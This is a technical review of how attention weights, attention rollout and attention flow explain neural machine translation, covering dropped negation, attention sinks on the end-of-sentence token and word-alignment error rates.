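The comparison shows that one-half is a poor estimate for deep decoders. Most of these models have 28 to 48 layers and some have as many as 80, far more than the original translation Transformer. The comparison also concerns average influence by position, so it doesn't show that the improved version picks out the right words in a particular sentence.

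### Rollout loses detail with depth

Even without a mask, multiplying many attention matrices tends to make the rows of the product alike. In *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) measured this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows. It is 1 when two rows have nothing in common and 0 when all the rows are identical.

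In the two-token example, the coefficient is 0.3 for A₁ and 0.6 for A₂. The full rollout matrix is [[0.51, 0.49], [0.33, 0.67]], and its coefficient is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. For larger matrices, the coefficient of a product can't exceed the product of the coefficients. This bound alone doesn't prove that the rollout's coefficient falls to zero as layers are added, because the coefficients of later layers could get closer and closer to 1.

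Biccari and colleagues trained Transformers of different depths to predict people's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement. The coefficient was 0.17 with three layers, 0.047 with five, 0.012 with seven and about 0.0000015 with 20. So in the deepest models, rollout produces practically the same list of important inputs for every position. The accuracy of the predictions barely changed with depth. Rollout's ranking of all 72 measurements had almost no correlation with one based on gradients, although the two often shared several of their top six.

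If a six-layer translation encoder behaved like this, rollout would be nearly useless for finding which source word a target token came from, because tracing the weights back from any encoder position the decoder attended to would give almost the same answer. These models don't process language, so the figures may not carry over. Ferrando and colleagues measured a token's own share at 41 percent in a six-layer encoder, which suggests that real translation encoders keep their positions quite distinct. But under the one-half rule, the direct path through six residual connections retains only 1.6 percent, and the rest of a token's own share has to come from attention weights that lead back to it. Some of the loss of detail may therefore come from rollout's assumptions rather than from the model.

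### From the encoder to the decoder

Tracing a target token back to the source requires adding cross-attention to the graph. Suppose the two tokens in the example are "not" and "go", and the two layers make up the encoder. At some step, the decoder gives the position of "not" a cross-attention weight of 0.2 and the position of "go" a weight of 0.8. Multiplying these weights by the encoder's rollout gives "not" a share of 0.2 × 0.51 + 0.8 × 0.33, or about 0.37, and "go" about 0.63. Most of the share of "not" comes through the position of "go", which cross-attention alone can't show.

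A decoder has several layers, each with its own cross-attention. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, used as a baseline a simple version of rollout that multiplies the decoder's self-attention rollout, the last layer of cross-attention and the encoder's rollout. In a six-layer decoder, this ignores five of the six cross-attention layers through which source information enters.

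A complete version has to add the source information from each layer to what the target prefix has already picked up in the layers below. Ferrando and colleagues do this in ALTI+, which uses measured contributions of vectors instead of attention weights. With attention weights and the one-half rule, the same recursion would be

R_l = 0.5 S_l R_(l−1) + 0.5 C_l E

Here E is the encoder's rollout, S_l is the corrected self-attention of decoder layer l, C_l is that layer's cross-attention, and R_l contains the resulting shares of the source tokens, with R₀ = 0.

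Under this formula, the source's total share is 0.5 after one layer, 0.75 after two and 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 0.984, after six, regardless of the sentence or the attention weights. It would therefore be the same for an accurate translation and a hallucination. Plain rollout can divide the source's share among the source words, but it can't measure how much the model relied on the source.

To compute attention flow, Metzger and colleagues connect the encoder's final positions to every layer of the decoder, using the cross-attention weights as capacities. They then compute the maximum flow from a source token to the decoder position that predicts the next token. *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) also applies flow from the decoder to the source words, to study dropped negation.

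In one of Metzger and colleagues' examples, an English–German model translated "The pilot" in "The pilot lost her suitcase" as "Der Pilot", which means a male pilot. They computed flow separately for individual heads. One head had high flow from "pilot", "lost" and "her", and another from "pilot" and "suitcase". They concluded that the head with flow from "her" was the one to examine for the cause of the error. This is a reasonable lead, but they did not switch off or alter the head to see whether the translation changed.

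Their method also follows the same head number through all the layers, even though each layer combines the results of all its heads and every head in the next layer can use them. Abnar and Zuidema suggest the safer procedure of looking at one head in the layer of interest and combining the heads in all the layers below.

### What the graph leaves out

Both methods replace each layer with a table of weights. Like raw attention, the table omits the value vectors and the projections that produce them. It also omits normalisation and the feed-forward networks. A feed-forward network can't move information between positions, but it can amplify or remove information already at a position. A source word may therefore have a strong connection to the decoder in the graph even if a feed-forward network has removed most of the word's information.

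Even the attention weights are not always meaningful. Brunner and colleagues proved that infinitely many sets of weights produce the same output when the number of tokens in an input exceeds the dimension of a head's value vectors (64 in BERT). They propose subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect, and Abnar and Zuidema suggest building their graph from what remains. The problem is minor for translating single sentences, since few have more than 64 tokens, but it would affect models that translate whole documents.

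## Dropped negation: a test of attention weights and attention flow

Negation is a convenient test case for explanations of omission because the source word that should have produced a missing "not" is easy to identify. Researchers can therefore collect many omissions of the same kind and compare them with sentences where the model kept the negation. The 2017 case study of "bu" did not include this comparison. Tang, Rönchen and colleagues made it in *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), using both raw attention and attention flow.

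The researchers trained Transformers to translate between English and German (5.9 million sentence pairs) and between English and Chinese (24.7 million), in both directions. For Chinese, they tested the models on NegPar, a collection of four Sherlock Holmes stories with Chinese translations. Annotators had marked each negation cue, the event it negates and its scope, which is the whole stretch of the sentence that the negation affects. In "There was no response", for example, "no" is the cue and "response" is the event. For German, the researchers took sentences with negation from an existing test set. Such models are usually tested on news, so the error rates on Victorian detective fiction may not be typical.

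### How often the models dropped a cue

Tang and colleagues sorted the translations by hand into five categories: correct, rephrased, reordered, incorrect and dropped. In a correct translation, the negation cue is translated as a negation cue. A rephrased translation keeps the meaning without a cue, as when the model turned "bu xi fei yong" (spare no expense) into "able to spend enough money". In a reordered translation, the negation applies to the wrong part of the sentence. In an incorrect translation, the cue is present, but the model mistranslated the event or reversed the meaning. In a dropped translation, the cue has no counterpart. Accuracy is the share of translations that are correct or rephrased.

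| Direction | Correct | Rephrased | Reordered | Incorrect | Dropped | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 258 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 95.7% |
| German–English | 232 | 5 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 94.8% |
| English–Chinese | 393 | 15 | 3 | 10 | 16 | 93.4% |
| Chinese–English | 451 | 65 | 3 | 21 | 23 | 91.7% |

Omission is the most common error in three of the four directions, though for Chinese–English it leads by only two cases. Reordering, which was the more serious problem in older statistical systems, affects less than one percent of cues in every direction. Overall, the models dropped only 46 of 1,528 cues, which leaves few errors to study.

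In one case of dropped negation, the Chinese sentence is about a man called Murillo finding something out, and it begins with "bu xing", literally "not fortunate". The model translated "xing" but skipped "bu", producing "fortunately, Murillo knew that".

A larger automatic test also suggests that the model tends to omit negation. Tang and colleagues took human translations into Chinese and either deleted a negation cue (2,005 cases) or inserted one (3,062 cases), then checked whether the model gave the original a higher probability than the altered version. The model favored the original in 99.0 percent of the insertion cases but only 92.1 percent of the deletion cases. In the other 7.9 percent, it gave the human translation a higher probability without its negation, so the problem lies partly in the model's probabilities and not only in the search for a translation. English–German showed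 the same imbalance.

Tang and colleagues interpret this as a bias against sentences with negation. Length may explain some of it, because a translation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which are below one, and deleting a negation cue leaves fewer of them to multiply. This favors the shorter version unless the score corrects for length.

### Attention and flow to dropped cues

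If a model drops a cue, either the information about the negation did not reach the decoder or the decoder did not use it. To find out which, Tang and colleagues focused on English and Chinese, where the models made more errors.

For raw attention, they extracted the cross-attention weights from every decoder layer and averaged them over the heads. They also tried the maximum over the heads, in case a single head specialised in negation, and reached the same conclusion. The sentences came from NegPar's development set, which contains 173 English and 231 Chinese cues and is the smaller of the two parts used in the manual evaluation.

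They first compared the model's own translations with forced decoding, in which the decoder must output the human translation. The dropped cues received much less attention in the model's own translations than under forced decoding, which suggested that low attention might indicate an omission.

In practice there is no human translation to compare with, so Tang and colleagues next compared dropped cues with correctly translated ones. Attention weight correlated only weakly with whether a cue was dropped. The largest absolute Spearman correlation in any layer was 0.15 for English–Chinese and 0.23 for Chinese–English. The weights on correctly translated cues ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, and most of the weights on dropped cues fell within that range. Tang and colleagues concluded that raw attention cannot detect dropped negation.

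They then computed attention flow from three decoder layers to the cue's word vector at the bottom of the encoder. The flow columns are averages over each group of cues:

| Direction | Decoder layer | Flow, translated cues | Flow, dropped cues | Absolute correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | 2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| English–Chinese | 4 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| English–Chinese | 6 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
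| Chinese–English | 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Chinese–English | 4 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| Chinese–English | 6 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.07 |

All the averages lie between 0.70 and 0.91. Tang and colleagues take this to mean that most of the information about the cue reached the decoder, so a lack of information cannot have caused the omissions. They also see little promise in detecting or repairing dropped negation through attention, for instance with coverage models, which track the source words that have already received attention.

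These are separate conclusions, one about detection and one about location, and the evidence for each has a different weakness.

### Weak correlations and rare errors

When one of the two variables has only two values, such as "dropped" and "translated", the Spearman correlation can't reach 1, and if one of the values is rare, its maximum is well below 1. A correlation of 0.23 is therefore stronger than it looks.

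Suppose a model drops 5 of 100 cues, and those five have the lowest attention weights. Attention then separates dropped cues from translated ones perfectly, but the correlation is only about 0.38. This is because most of the differences in rank are among the 95 translated cues, which all have the same outcome.

The exact relationship takes a few steps. Let p be the share of dropped cues. Rank all the cues by attention weight and scale the ranks to run from 0 to 1. These ranks have a standard deviation of 1/√12, and the dropped/translated variable has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The average ranks of the two groups differ by AUC − 0.5. The correlation ρ is this difference multiplied by the ratio of the second standard deviation to the first:

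ρ = (AUC − 0.5) · 2√(3p(1 − p))

With perfect separation, AUC is 1 and ρ reaches its ceiling of √(3p(1 − p)). Solving for AUC gives

AUC = 0.5 + ρ / (2√(3p(1 − p)))

In *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant R² via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula*, Dey and Zipunnikov (2019) also point out that AUC is a linear function of the Spearman correlation in this situation, with a conversion that depends on how common the cases are.

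Tang and colleagues don't report AUC, but their figures allow an estimate. Counting only dropped and correct translations, p is 16/409 for English–Chinese and 23/474 for Chinese–English. With the largest correlation for each method, the results are:

| Method | Direction | Correlation | Ceiling | Implied AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | English–Chinese | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Raw attention | Chinese–English | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
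| Attention flow | English–Chinese | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Attention flow | Chinese–English | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.70 |

So for Chinese–English, raw attention would rank a random dropped cue and a random translated cue in the right order about four times out of five. This is a much stronger relationship than the "almost no correlation" the paper describes.

The calculation ignores ties and assumes that the published correlations compare only these two groups. If they cover all five categories, the calculation doesn't apply. The paper doesn't give the share of dropped cues in the development set, so the calculation assumes it was the same as in the full evaluation. If that share was twice as high, the AUCs for raw attention would be about 0.66 and 0.72.

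The published correlations are also absolute values, so they don't show whether the dropped or the translated cues had higher weights. For English–Chinese, average attention flow was slightly higher for the dropped negation cues than for the translated ones. A detector would therefore have to treat high flow as a sign of a dropped cue, which makes little sense if omissions come from a lack of information.

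Chance is also a concern because the groups are so small. At the overall rates, the development set would contain only about six dropped English cues and nine dropped Chinese ones. If attention were unrelated to the outcome, the correlation in a single layer would still vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.08 for English–Chinese and 0.07 for Chinese–English. The English–Chinese correlation of 0.15 is less than two standard deviations from zero and is the highest of six layers, so it could easily be due to chance. The Chinese–English correlation of 0.23 is more than three standard deviations from zero, so it is harder to dismiss as chance.

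Even an AUC of 0.81 is too low for a good detector of such a rare error. If the weights in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold low enough to catch half of the 23 dropped Chinese cues would also flag about 50 of the 451 correct ones, so only about one flagged cue in five would be a real omission. That might help in choosing which sentences a person should check first, but it would not be accurate enough to correct translations automatically.

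The overlap between the ranges, from 0.01 to 0.68, adds little to the argument. A range depends only on its two most extreme cases, so a single correctly translated cue with a weight of 0.01 is enough to put nearly every dropped cue inside the range.

### What a high flow value means

The claim that the information reached the decoder is based on the flow values of 0.70 to 0.91, but flow is an upper limit. Abnar and Zuidema write that it computes the "maximum possibility" of a token's identity reaching a higher layer.

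The earlier example with the tokens "not" and "go" shows how loose this limit is. The decoder's cross-attention weights were 0.2 on the position of "not" and 0.8 on the position of "go", and rollout gave "not" a share of about 0.37. Leaving aside the decoder's own layers, the maximum flow from the decoder to "not" is 0.6. Of this, 0.2 goes through the position of "not" and 0.4 through the position of "go", which is connected to "not" through the encoder's attention. If the cross-attention weight on "not" fell to zero, the flow would still be 0.4.

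The flow to a negation cue means little without the flow to other source words. In the example, the flow to "not" is 0.6, but the flow to "go", computed in the same way, is 1.0, so 0.6 doesn't mean that most of what the decoder received came from "not". Tang and colleagues compare dropped cues with translated cues but don't report the flow to any other kind of word, so we can't tell whether 0.70 is high or ordinary.

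They also represent each cue by the highest flow to it at any decoder step, which raises the values further. Suppose the cross-attention weights at another step are reversed, with 0.8 on "not" and 0.2 on "go". The flow to "not" is then 0.9, so the cue gets a value of 0.9 even if the model was writing an unrelated word at that step.

This matters a lot for omissions, because the information has to be available when the model generates the word that should express it. In the Murillo sentence, the error occurred at the beginning, when the model generated "fortunately". A strong connection to "bu" when it generated "knew" would have come too late to prevent the error, but would still raise the maximum.

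The maximum may also favour some decoder positions, since Tang and colleagues don't describe a correction for position like the one Metzger and colleagues later used.

Flow may be a poor tool for telling the two groups apart. Abnar and Zuidema observed that it spreads its scores over the most attended tokens without distinguishing sharply among them. They considered this an advantage in their encoder experiments, but with dropped negation it could be why flow correlates more weakly with the outcome than raw attention does.

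None of this shows that the negation was lost on the way to the decoder. It may well have been, but flow values could be high whether or not it was lost.

### Attention before and after the word is written

In the forced-decoding comparison, by contrast, the cue received much more attention when the model had to write the human translation. This seems to suggest that the model dropped the cue because it gave the cue too little attention, but the model could instead have given the cue little attention because it was already going to drop it.

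The model computes its attention weights before it chooses each token, so if its own translation and the human one matched up to the negation, the weights at the step where the negation belongs would be the same. Any difference between the two runs must therefore come from steps after the translations diverge. Some of those steps may come before the negation, where different wording has led the decoder to attend to different source words, and others come after it.

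Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, give a reason to suspect the later steps. They first extracted word links from attention in the usual way, linking each target token to the source token with the highest weight at the step that produces the target token. They then tried using the weights one step later, when the target token has become part of the prefix. This change, together with a suitable choice of layer, lowered the alignment error rate from 36.9 to 28.1 percent for Chinese–English and from 40.3 to 27.3 percent for English–Chinese.

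They also tried to recover tokens from the decoder's vectors in a German–English model. A small neural network identified the token just written more than 98 percent of the time in every layer, but it identified the token about to be written only 83.5 percent of the time in the best layer. The third of the model's six layers was best at linking the token just written to its source word, and the fifth was best for the next token.

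Once forced decoding has put a "not" into the prefix, the decoder probably attends to the source cue at the next step, regardless of what caused the "not" to be written. The extra attention could therefore be a result of writing the negation.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà make a related point about forced decoding. The links between source words and the token just written may be very accurate but show little about how the source influenced the model's output.

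A fairer comparison would use only the weights at the step where the model could still have written the negation. An even better test would increase the weight on the negation cue at that step and check whether the negation appears, but Tang and colleagues report neither.

### Rephrased negation in the training data

Since attention seemed to offer no explanation, Tang and colleagues looked at the training data. Human translators often express a negation without a cue such as "not", as when "not expensive" becomes "cheap". A model trained on many such pairs might learn only a weak link between cues in the two languages, and then sometimes drop the cue without rewording the sentence to keep the negation.

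To estimate how common this is, they searched the English–Chinese training data for negation cues (nine English words and eight Chinese characters). In 17.4 percent of the sentence pairs, only one side had a cue. It was the Chinese side in 4.16 million pairs and the English side in 0.15 million. Both sides had a cue in 2.60 million pairs.

By this count, about 62 percent of the Chinese sentences with a cue have an English translation without one, which is hard to believe. When Tang and colleagues checked 100 random pairs by hand, they found that the search had misclassified 30. It missed English words with negative prefixes, such as "unknown", and it counted the "fei" in "nan fei" (South Africa) as a negation. Both mistakes can easily create false mismatches. If the 100 pairs came from the whole corpus, the search's error rate is higher than the mismatch rate it found. Tang and colleagues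 acknowledge that the count is only a rough approximation.

The direction of the mismatches fits one result of the manual evaluation. The Chinese–English model rephrased 11.6 percent of its cues, and the English–Chinese model only 3.4 percent. But it fits the omissions poorly. Only about 5 percent of the English sentences with a cue in the training data have a Chinese translation without one, yet the English–Chinese model dropped 3.7 percent of its cues, nearly as many as the 4.1 percent for Chinese–English. If mismatched pairs were the main cause of dropped negation, we would expect a much larger difference between the two directions.

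A broader version of the idea may fit better. *Understanding and Addressing the Under-Translation Problem from the Perspective of Decoding Objective* (2024) finds that models are more likely to drop source words that have many possible translations. Each of these translations has a low probability, so an output that omits the word can score higher.

For example, if a model splits a probability of 0.65 evenly among three negative wordings of a clause and gives a positive wording 0.35, each negative wording gets about 0.22. The positive wording is then the most probable single translation, even though negation is more probable overall. This could happen when translating into either Chinese or English, since Chinese has several common negation cues and English has "not", "never", "without" and negative prefixes. Rephrased pairs in the training data would add to this variety but need not be its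 main source. The 2024 paper is about under-translated words in general, so its findings don't establish that this is why models drop negation.

Tang and colleagues suggest removing the mismatched pairs from the training data, but they did not train a model on the filtered data to see whether it dropped fewer cues. Filtering might make the remaining examples more consistent, but with their word list it would discard more than half of the pairs with a Chinese cue, including many good translations.

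### Negation inside idioms

Some omissions have a more specific cause. The software that divides Chinese text into words may treat one of the language's many fixed four-character expressions as a single unit. One example is "wu bing shen yin", literally "no disease groan cry", which describes someone who moans without being ill. The model did not translate "wu" (no).

Tang and colleagues split such expressions into separate characters and ran the model again. This time it translated "wu", and the change fixed a few other errors. But the model still didn't translate the second "bu" in "bu gao bu ai" (neither tall nor short).

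The test is small, and the paper doesn't report how many errors it fixed. The model was also trained on text segmented in the usual way, so the split expressions were unfamiliar input. But this is the only experiment in the study that changes a suspected cause and checks whether the omission goes away, so for these few cases it is better evidence than any of the correlations. It also shows a limit of attention as a measure. If an idiom enters the model as one token, the negation cue has no position of its own, so the weight on that token can't be divided between the negation and the rest of the idiom.

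### What classifiers could recover

Examining a model's vectors is a more direct way to find out whether the model has information about negation. Tang and colleagues trained probes, small neural networks that predict from one token's vector whether the token is a negation cue. If a probe succeeds, the vector contains the information in some form, though the translation model may not use it.

On the Chinese test sentences, a probe of the encoder found 58 percent of the cues, and 89 percent of its cue labels were correct. A probe of the last decoder layer found 36 percent, and 69 percent of its cue labels were correct. An earlier method, which transferred the English annotations to Chinese through word links, found 38 percent.

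However, the encoder figures come from the first layer, and probes of higher layers were worse at finding cues. Tang and colleagues suggest that in those layers the cue's vector has mixed with information about the rest of the negation, which makes the cue harder to detect. The decoder uses only the output of the last encoder layer, so the first-layer figures don't show how clearly that output represents the cue. Probes of higher layers were better at finding the event and the scope, which suggests that the encoder spreads information about a negation over the words it affects. The decoder could then get that information without attending to the cue itself.

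Tang and colleagues also probed encoder vectors from sentences where the Chinese–English model had translated the negation correctly and from sentences where it had not. The probes did worse on the wrongly translated sentences, especially at finding cues. This suggests that some errors begin in the encoder, before cross-attention. But the comparison left out dropped cues, so it applies only to negations that the model translated wrongly. Running the same probe on the 23 dropped Chinese cues would have shown whether the encoder had represented them less clearly than the cues the model translated.

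## Why attention gathers on the end-of-sentence token

Tang and colleagues measured how much attention each negation cue received, but in a Transformer, a large part of the cross-attention often goes to the special token that marks the end of the source sentence, or to the full stop just before it, rather than to any word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà studied why this happens in German–English models trained on 1.9 million sentence pairs. They trained the model from five random starting points to make sure the pattern wasn't specific to one training run.

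Word links inferred from attention were compared with hand-drawn links for 508 sentence pairs. In the best layer, three kinds of error involving the end-of-sentence token or the final full stop made up 60.6 percent of all alignment errors.

### A large weight on an almost empty vector

A Transformer learns keys and values separately, so a token can have a key that attracts attention and a value close to zero. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that the value vectors of the end-of-sentence token have almost zero length. In one of the five models, the final full stop had this role instead, so the choice of token seems to be partly an accident of training.

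To see the effect on a translation, let αⱼ be the attention weight on source token j, and f(xⱼ) its value vector after the head's last projection. Let r be the vector that arrives through the residual connection and represents the target prefix. Before normalisation, the output of cross-attention is

r + Σⱼ αⱼ f(xⱼ)

Suppose r has length 4, and the source consists of one content word, whose vector f also has length 4, and an end-of-sentence token, whose vector has length 0.1. If the content word gets a weight of 0.9, it adds a vector of length 3.6, almost as long as r. If the end-of-sentence token gets the 0.9 instead, it adds only 0.09, and the content word, with the remaining weight of 0.1, adds 0.4. The weights sum to one in both cases, but in the second the output is nearly the same as r, so the prefix largely determines what happens next.

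The softmax doesn't let a head give every token a low weight, but the head can get a similar effect by attending to a token whose vector is close to zero. *Attention Is All You Need* made this easy by separating keys from values. In the older recurrent design, the same encoder vector is used for both scoring and the weighted sum, so it is harder for a token to attract attention while contributing nothing. *Learning When to Attend for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) added an explicit alternative, a "sentinel" that the decoder can use when it doesn't need the source, and this raised Chinese–English quality by 0.8 BLEU.

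The explanation comes from work on BERT. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator token, which marks the boundary between two pieces of text. Gradients indicated that changing this attention would barely alter the model's output, so the paper suggested that attending to the separator works as a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing.

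Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the lengths of the vectors in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. For separator tokens, the Spearman correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, so heads that gave a separator more weight tended to have a shorter vector for it. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

A large weight alone doesn't prove that a head is doing nothing. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, show that a no-op of this kind requires a short value vector. If one token gets at least 1 − ε of the weight, no value vector is longer than V, and the head's output is no longer than δ, then the length of that token's value vector is at most

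(δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

With a weight of 0.95, a V of 4 and a δ of 0.1, the limit is about 0.32. Researchers also found tokens in image models that attracted just as much attention but had value vectors of normal length. These tokens spread shared information to all positions. The two cases look the same in a plot of attention weights.

An end-of-sentence token could do the same in translation, because its encoder vector can gather information from the whole sentence. The short value vectors rule this out for Ferrando and Costa-jussà's models. Ferrando and colleagues later reported value vectors of similar length in M2M, a model that translates between 100 languages.

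Newer designs can turn a head off directly. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes gated attention, which multiplies a head's output by learned numbers between 0 and 1. A gated head no longer needs to attend to an empty token. Its attention weights would still not show how much of the source gets through, since that now depends on the gate.

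### Words that follow from the prefix

Attention to the final tokens is useful when the prefix largely determines the next token. In Ferrando and Costa-jussà's sentence with the missing "Commissioner", for example, the greeting "liebe Kolleginnen und Kollegen" (dear colleagues, in the feminine and masculine forms) becomes "ladies and gentlemen". After "ladies and", a model can produce "gentlemen" with almost no information from the German.

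Another example contains the name "Burtone". Translation models produce rare names in pieces, and attention to the final tokens tends to increase at the last piece of a word. A name is a less clear case than a set phrase, because the model may need the source to produce "Burtone" rather than "Burton".

The model may not have really omitted "Commissioner". Its line, "Mr, ladies and gentlemen", matches the human translation position by position, so it is probably a list of the model's top choices under forced decoding. If the human translation began with "Commissioner", the model's top choice at the first step may have been "Mr". At the second step, its prefix would have contained the human translator's "Commissioner", which a comma naturally follows. Without forced decoding, the model might well have written "Mr Commissioner".

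Ferrando and Costa-jussà also broke the effect down by word class. It was strongest for adpositions (mostly prepositions, in English), at 49.1 percent, and weakest for auxiliary verbs, at 4.5 percent. Prepositions fit the explanation well, because the preceding verb or adjective often determines them, as in "depend on" or "interested in". The low figure for auxiliaries is more surprising, because auxiliaries are function words too. A likely reason is that "has", "will" and "would" carry tense and mood, which the model has to get from the source sentence.

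Particles also rely heavily on the prefix. The usual tagging scheme for English classes both "not" and the far more common infinitive "to" as particles, so the result for particles is only weak evidence about negation.

### Alignment with and without the final tokens

Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether vector length could improve the word links extracted from a translation model. They linked each target word to the source word with the longest weighted vector αf(x), rather than the one with the largest attention weight α. Suppose the end-of-sentence token has a weight of 0.6 and a vector f(x) of length 0.1, while a content word has a weight of 0.3 and a vector of length 4. The weighted lengths are 0.06 and 1.2, so the target word is linked to the content word instead of the end-of-sentence token.

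Ferrando and Costa-jussà tried a simpler correction that keeps the raw weights but masks the final tokens, so that they can't be chosen. These are the alignment error rates for German–English, with each link based on the step at which the model outputs the target word:

| Method | Alignment error rate |
|---|---|
| Raw attention weights, best layer | 47.7 |
| Weights multiplied by vector length | 41.4 |
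| Raw weights, final tokens masked | 39.3 |
| GIZA++ (statistical aligner) | 21.0 |

The improvement from using vector length is much larger than the variation between random seeds, which had a standard deviation of under two points. In a second set of models, with eight heads per layer instead of four, using vector length reduced the error rate from 49.3 to 43.4.

Masking does slightly better than vector length without using the value vectors, which suggests that vector length mainly corrects for the final tokens. But with masking, the error rate is still nearly twice that of GIZA++. Masking removes less than a fifth of the error, even though errors involving the final tokens made up 60.6 percent of the total.

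Part of the gap comes from how the measure works. Kobayashi and colleagues count a link to the end-of-sentence token as no link, which raises the error rate less than a wrong link does. Suppose people marked ten sure links, and a model gets five right and assigns the other five target words to the end-of-sentence token. Its error rate is 1 − (5 + 5)/(5 + 10), or 33 percent. If masking moves those five links to wrong words, the error rate rises to 1 − (5 + 5)/(10 + 10), or 50 percent. Masking helps only if many of the runner-up words are correct. Since it improves the rate to 39.3, many must be correct, but a good number must still be wrong.

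GIZA++ also has an advantage because it uses both complete sentences, while the model computes attention before it chooses the target word. Kobayashi and colleagues got much better results when, like Chen and colleagues, they linked source words to the target word the model had just written. The error rate was then 29.8 for raw weights and 25.0 with vector length, compared with 28.4 for fast_align, another statistical aligner.

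The layer that produced the 25.0 error rate also had the longest weighted source vectors on average. For the next word, links from this layer had an error rate of 83.0. So the layer that seems to take in the most from the source has attention that matches the word already written, and its weights are a poor guide to why the next word is wrong or missing.

### How much of a prediction attention explains

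Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that attention weights fail at word alignment but largely explain the model's predictions. Both can be true because comparing attention with human word alignments tests only whether an explanation is plausible. A link from "gentlemen" to the end-of-sentence token counts as an alignment error, but it may still faithfully explain a prediction that depends mostly on the preceding words, "ladies and".

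Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, offer some independent support. They replaced one word at a time with a vector of zeros, in the source or the target prefix, and measured how much the probability of the next word fell. For about three target words in ten, the most important word was in the prefix. In German–English, the alignment links found by this method had an error rate of 65.2 for those target words and 33.9 for those that depended most on a source word.

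However, fast_align also did worse on the prefix-driven words (38.5 against 22.6). It isn't a translation model and can't rely on a prefix, so some of these words must be hard to align.

The case for attention as an explanation is strongest for the balance between the source and the target prefix. Ferrando and Costa-jussà examined the prefix's influence using gradients, which don't quantify the relative contributions of source and prefix. Ferrando and colleagues later measured those contributions with ALTI+ and found that, in almost every layer, the residual connection contributed more when the end-of-sentence token received more attention.

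Even this applies only within a layer. In the first decoder layer, the residual vector r comes from the prefix alone, but in later layers it also contains source information added by the lower layers. A weight of 0.9 on the end-of-sentence token in the fifth layer means that this layer adds little, but the decoder may already have received the source information it requires in the second layer.

Attention is less convincing as an account of which source word mattered. Even when the final tokens are excluded, the weights are often highest on a different word from the one people chose. Some of these weights may also be faithful, but the no-op explanation doesn't cover them. In Li and colleagues' six-layer German–English model, attention in even the best layer had an error rate of 54.0, compared with 53.0 for links based only on how often words occur together in the training data.

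Wrong links are not always harmless, either. Li and colleagues checked which words of the human translation were missing from the model's German–English output. The output lacked 23.8 percent of the words that their erasure method linked correctly and 40.1 percent of those it linked wrongly. The difference was larger for source-driven words (22.3 against 39.0 percent) than for prefix-driven ones (30.5 against 41.4 percent). This fits the idea that a wrong link matters less when the word depends on the prefix.

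In one of their examples, the source is a Chinese headline meaning that Basescu, elected president of Romania, faces the challenge of forming a government. The model's translation, "Romanian president elected to form government", omits "mian lin" (faces). Their method linked "faces" in the human translation to the name Basescu instead of to "mian lin", and they suggest this may be related to the omission.

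A word's low probability could also cause its wrong link, rather than result from it. If the model gives "faces" a probability of 0.001, removing a source word can't lower it by more than 0.001, so tiny fluctuations decide which source word gets the link. A word the model was never likely to write will therefore tend to have a wrong link, whatever made it unlikely. The test may also count a word as missing when the model used a synonym, because Li and colleagues compared the output with a single human translation.

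### Consequences for omitted words

If the end-of-sentence token takes most of the attention, low weights on content words are normal. In *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Mutisya and Mugane (2026) measured this in NLLB-200, a translation model for 200 languages. When it translated from English into Swahili, Kikuyu, Somali and Luo, 78 to 87 percent of cross-attention went to special tokens, almost all of it to the end-of-sentence token. Content tokens together received 9 to 17 percent, compared with 17 to 20 percent for German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi.

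The English sentences had about 22 tokens on average. If 20 of these were content tokens, each would have received between 0.5 and 0.8 percent of the attention in the African-language translations, compared with 4.5 percent if the model had spread it evenly. A weight of 0.01 on "not" would therefore not be unusual in this model. The attention shares are averages over all layers and heads, so single heads may attend to words much more strongly. Some passages in the paper contradict its main table, including one that gives the language tag's share as 40 to 45 percent instead of about 2 percent.

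Mutisya and Mugane recommend removing special tokens and punctuation, then rescaling the remaining attention weights to sum to one. The end-of-sentence token is easy to filter out because it attracts attention through its identity as well as its position. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) inserted an end-of-sentence token elsewhere in a text, and it drew the most attention in 88 to 95 percent of tests on a model without gates.

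Filtering makes it easier to compare content words, but it discards the weight on the end-of-sentence token, which Ferrando and Costa-jussà found most meaningful. Suppose a head gives "not" a weight of 0.01, "go" 0.01 and the end-of-sentence token 0.98. After filtering, "not" and "go" have 0.5 each, as if the head had divided all its attention between them, even though it may have added almost nothing from either word. Mutisya and Mugane did not measure value vectors, so it isn't clear how often this happens in NLLB-200.

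The same problem affects attempts to detect omissions by adding up the attention each source word receives over the whole translation and treating a low total as a warning sign. The totals depend on how often the decoder attended to the end-of-sentence token, so in a sentence full of set phrases and prepositions, words that the model translated well may still have low totals.

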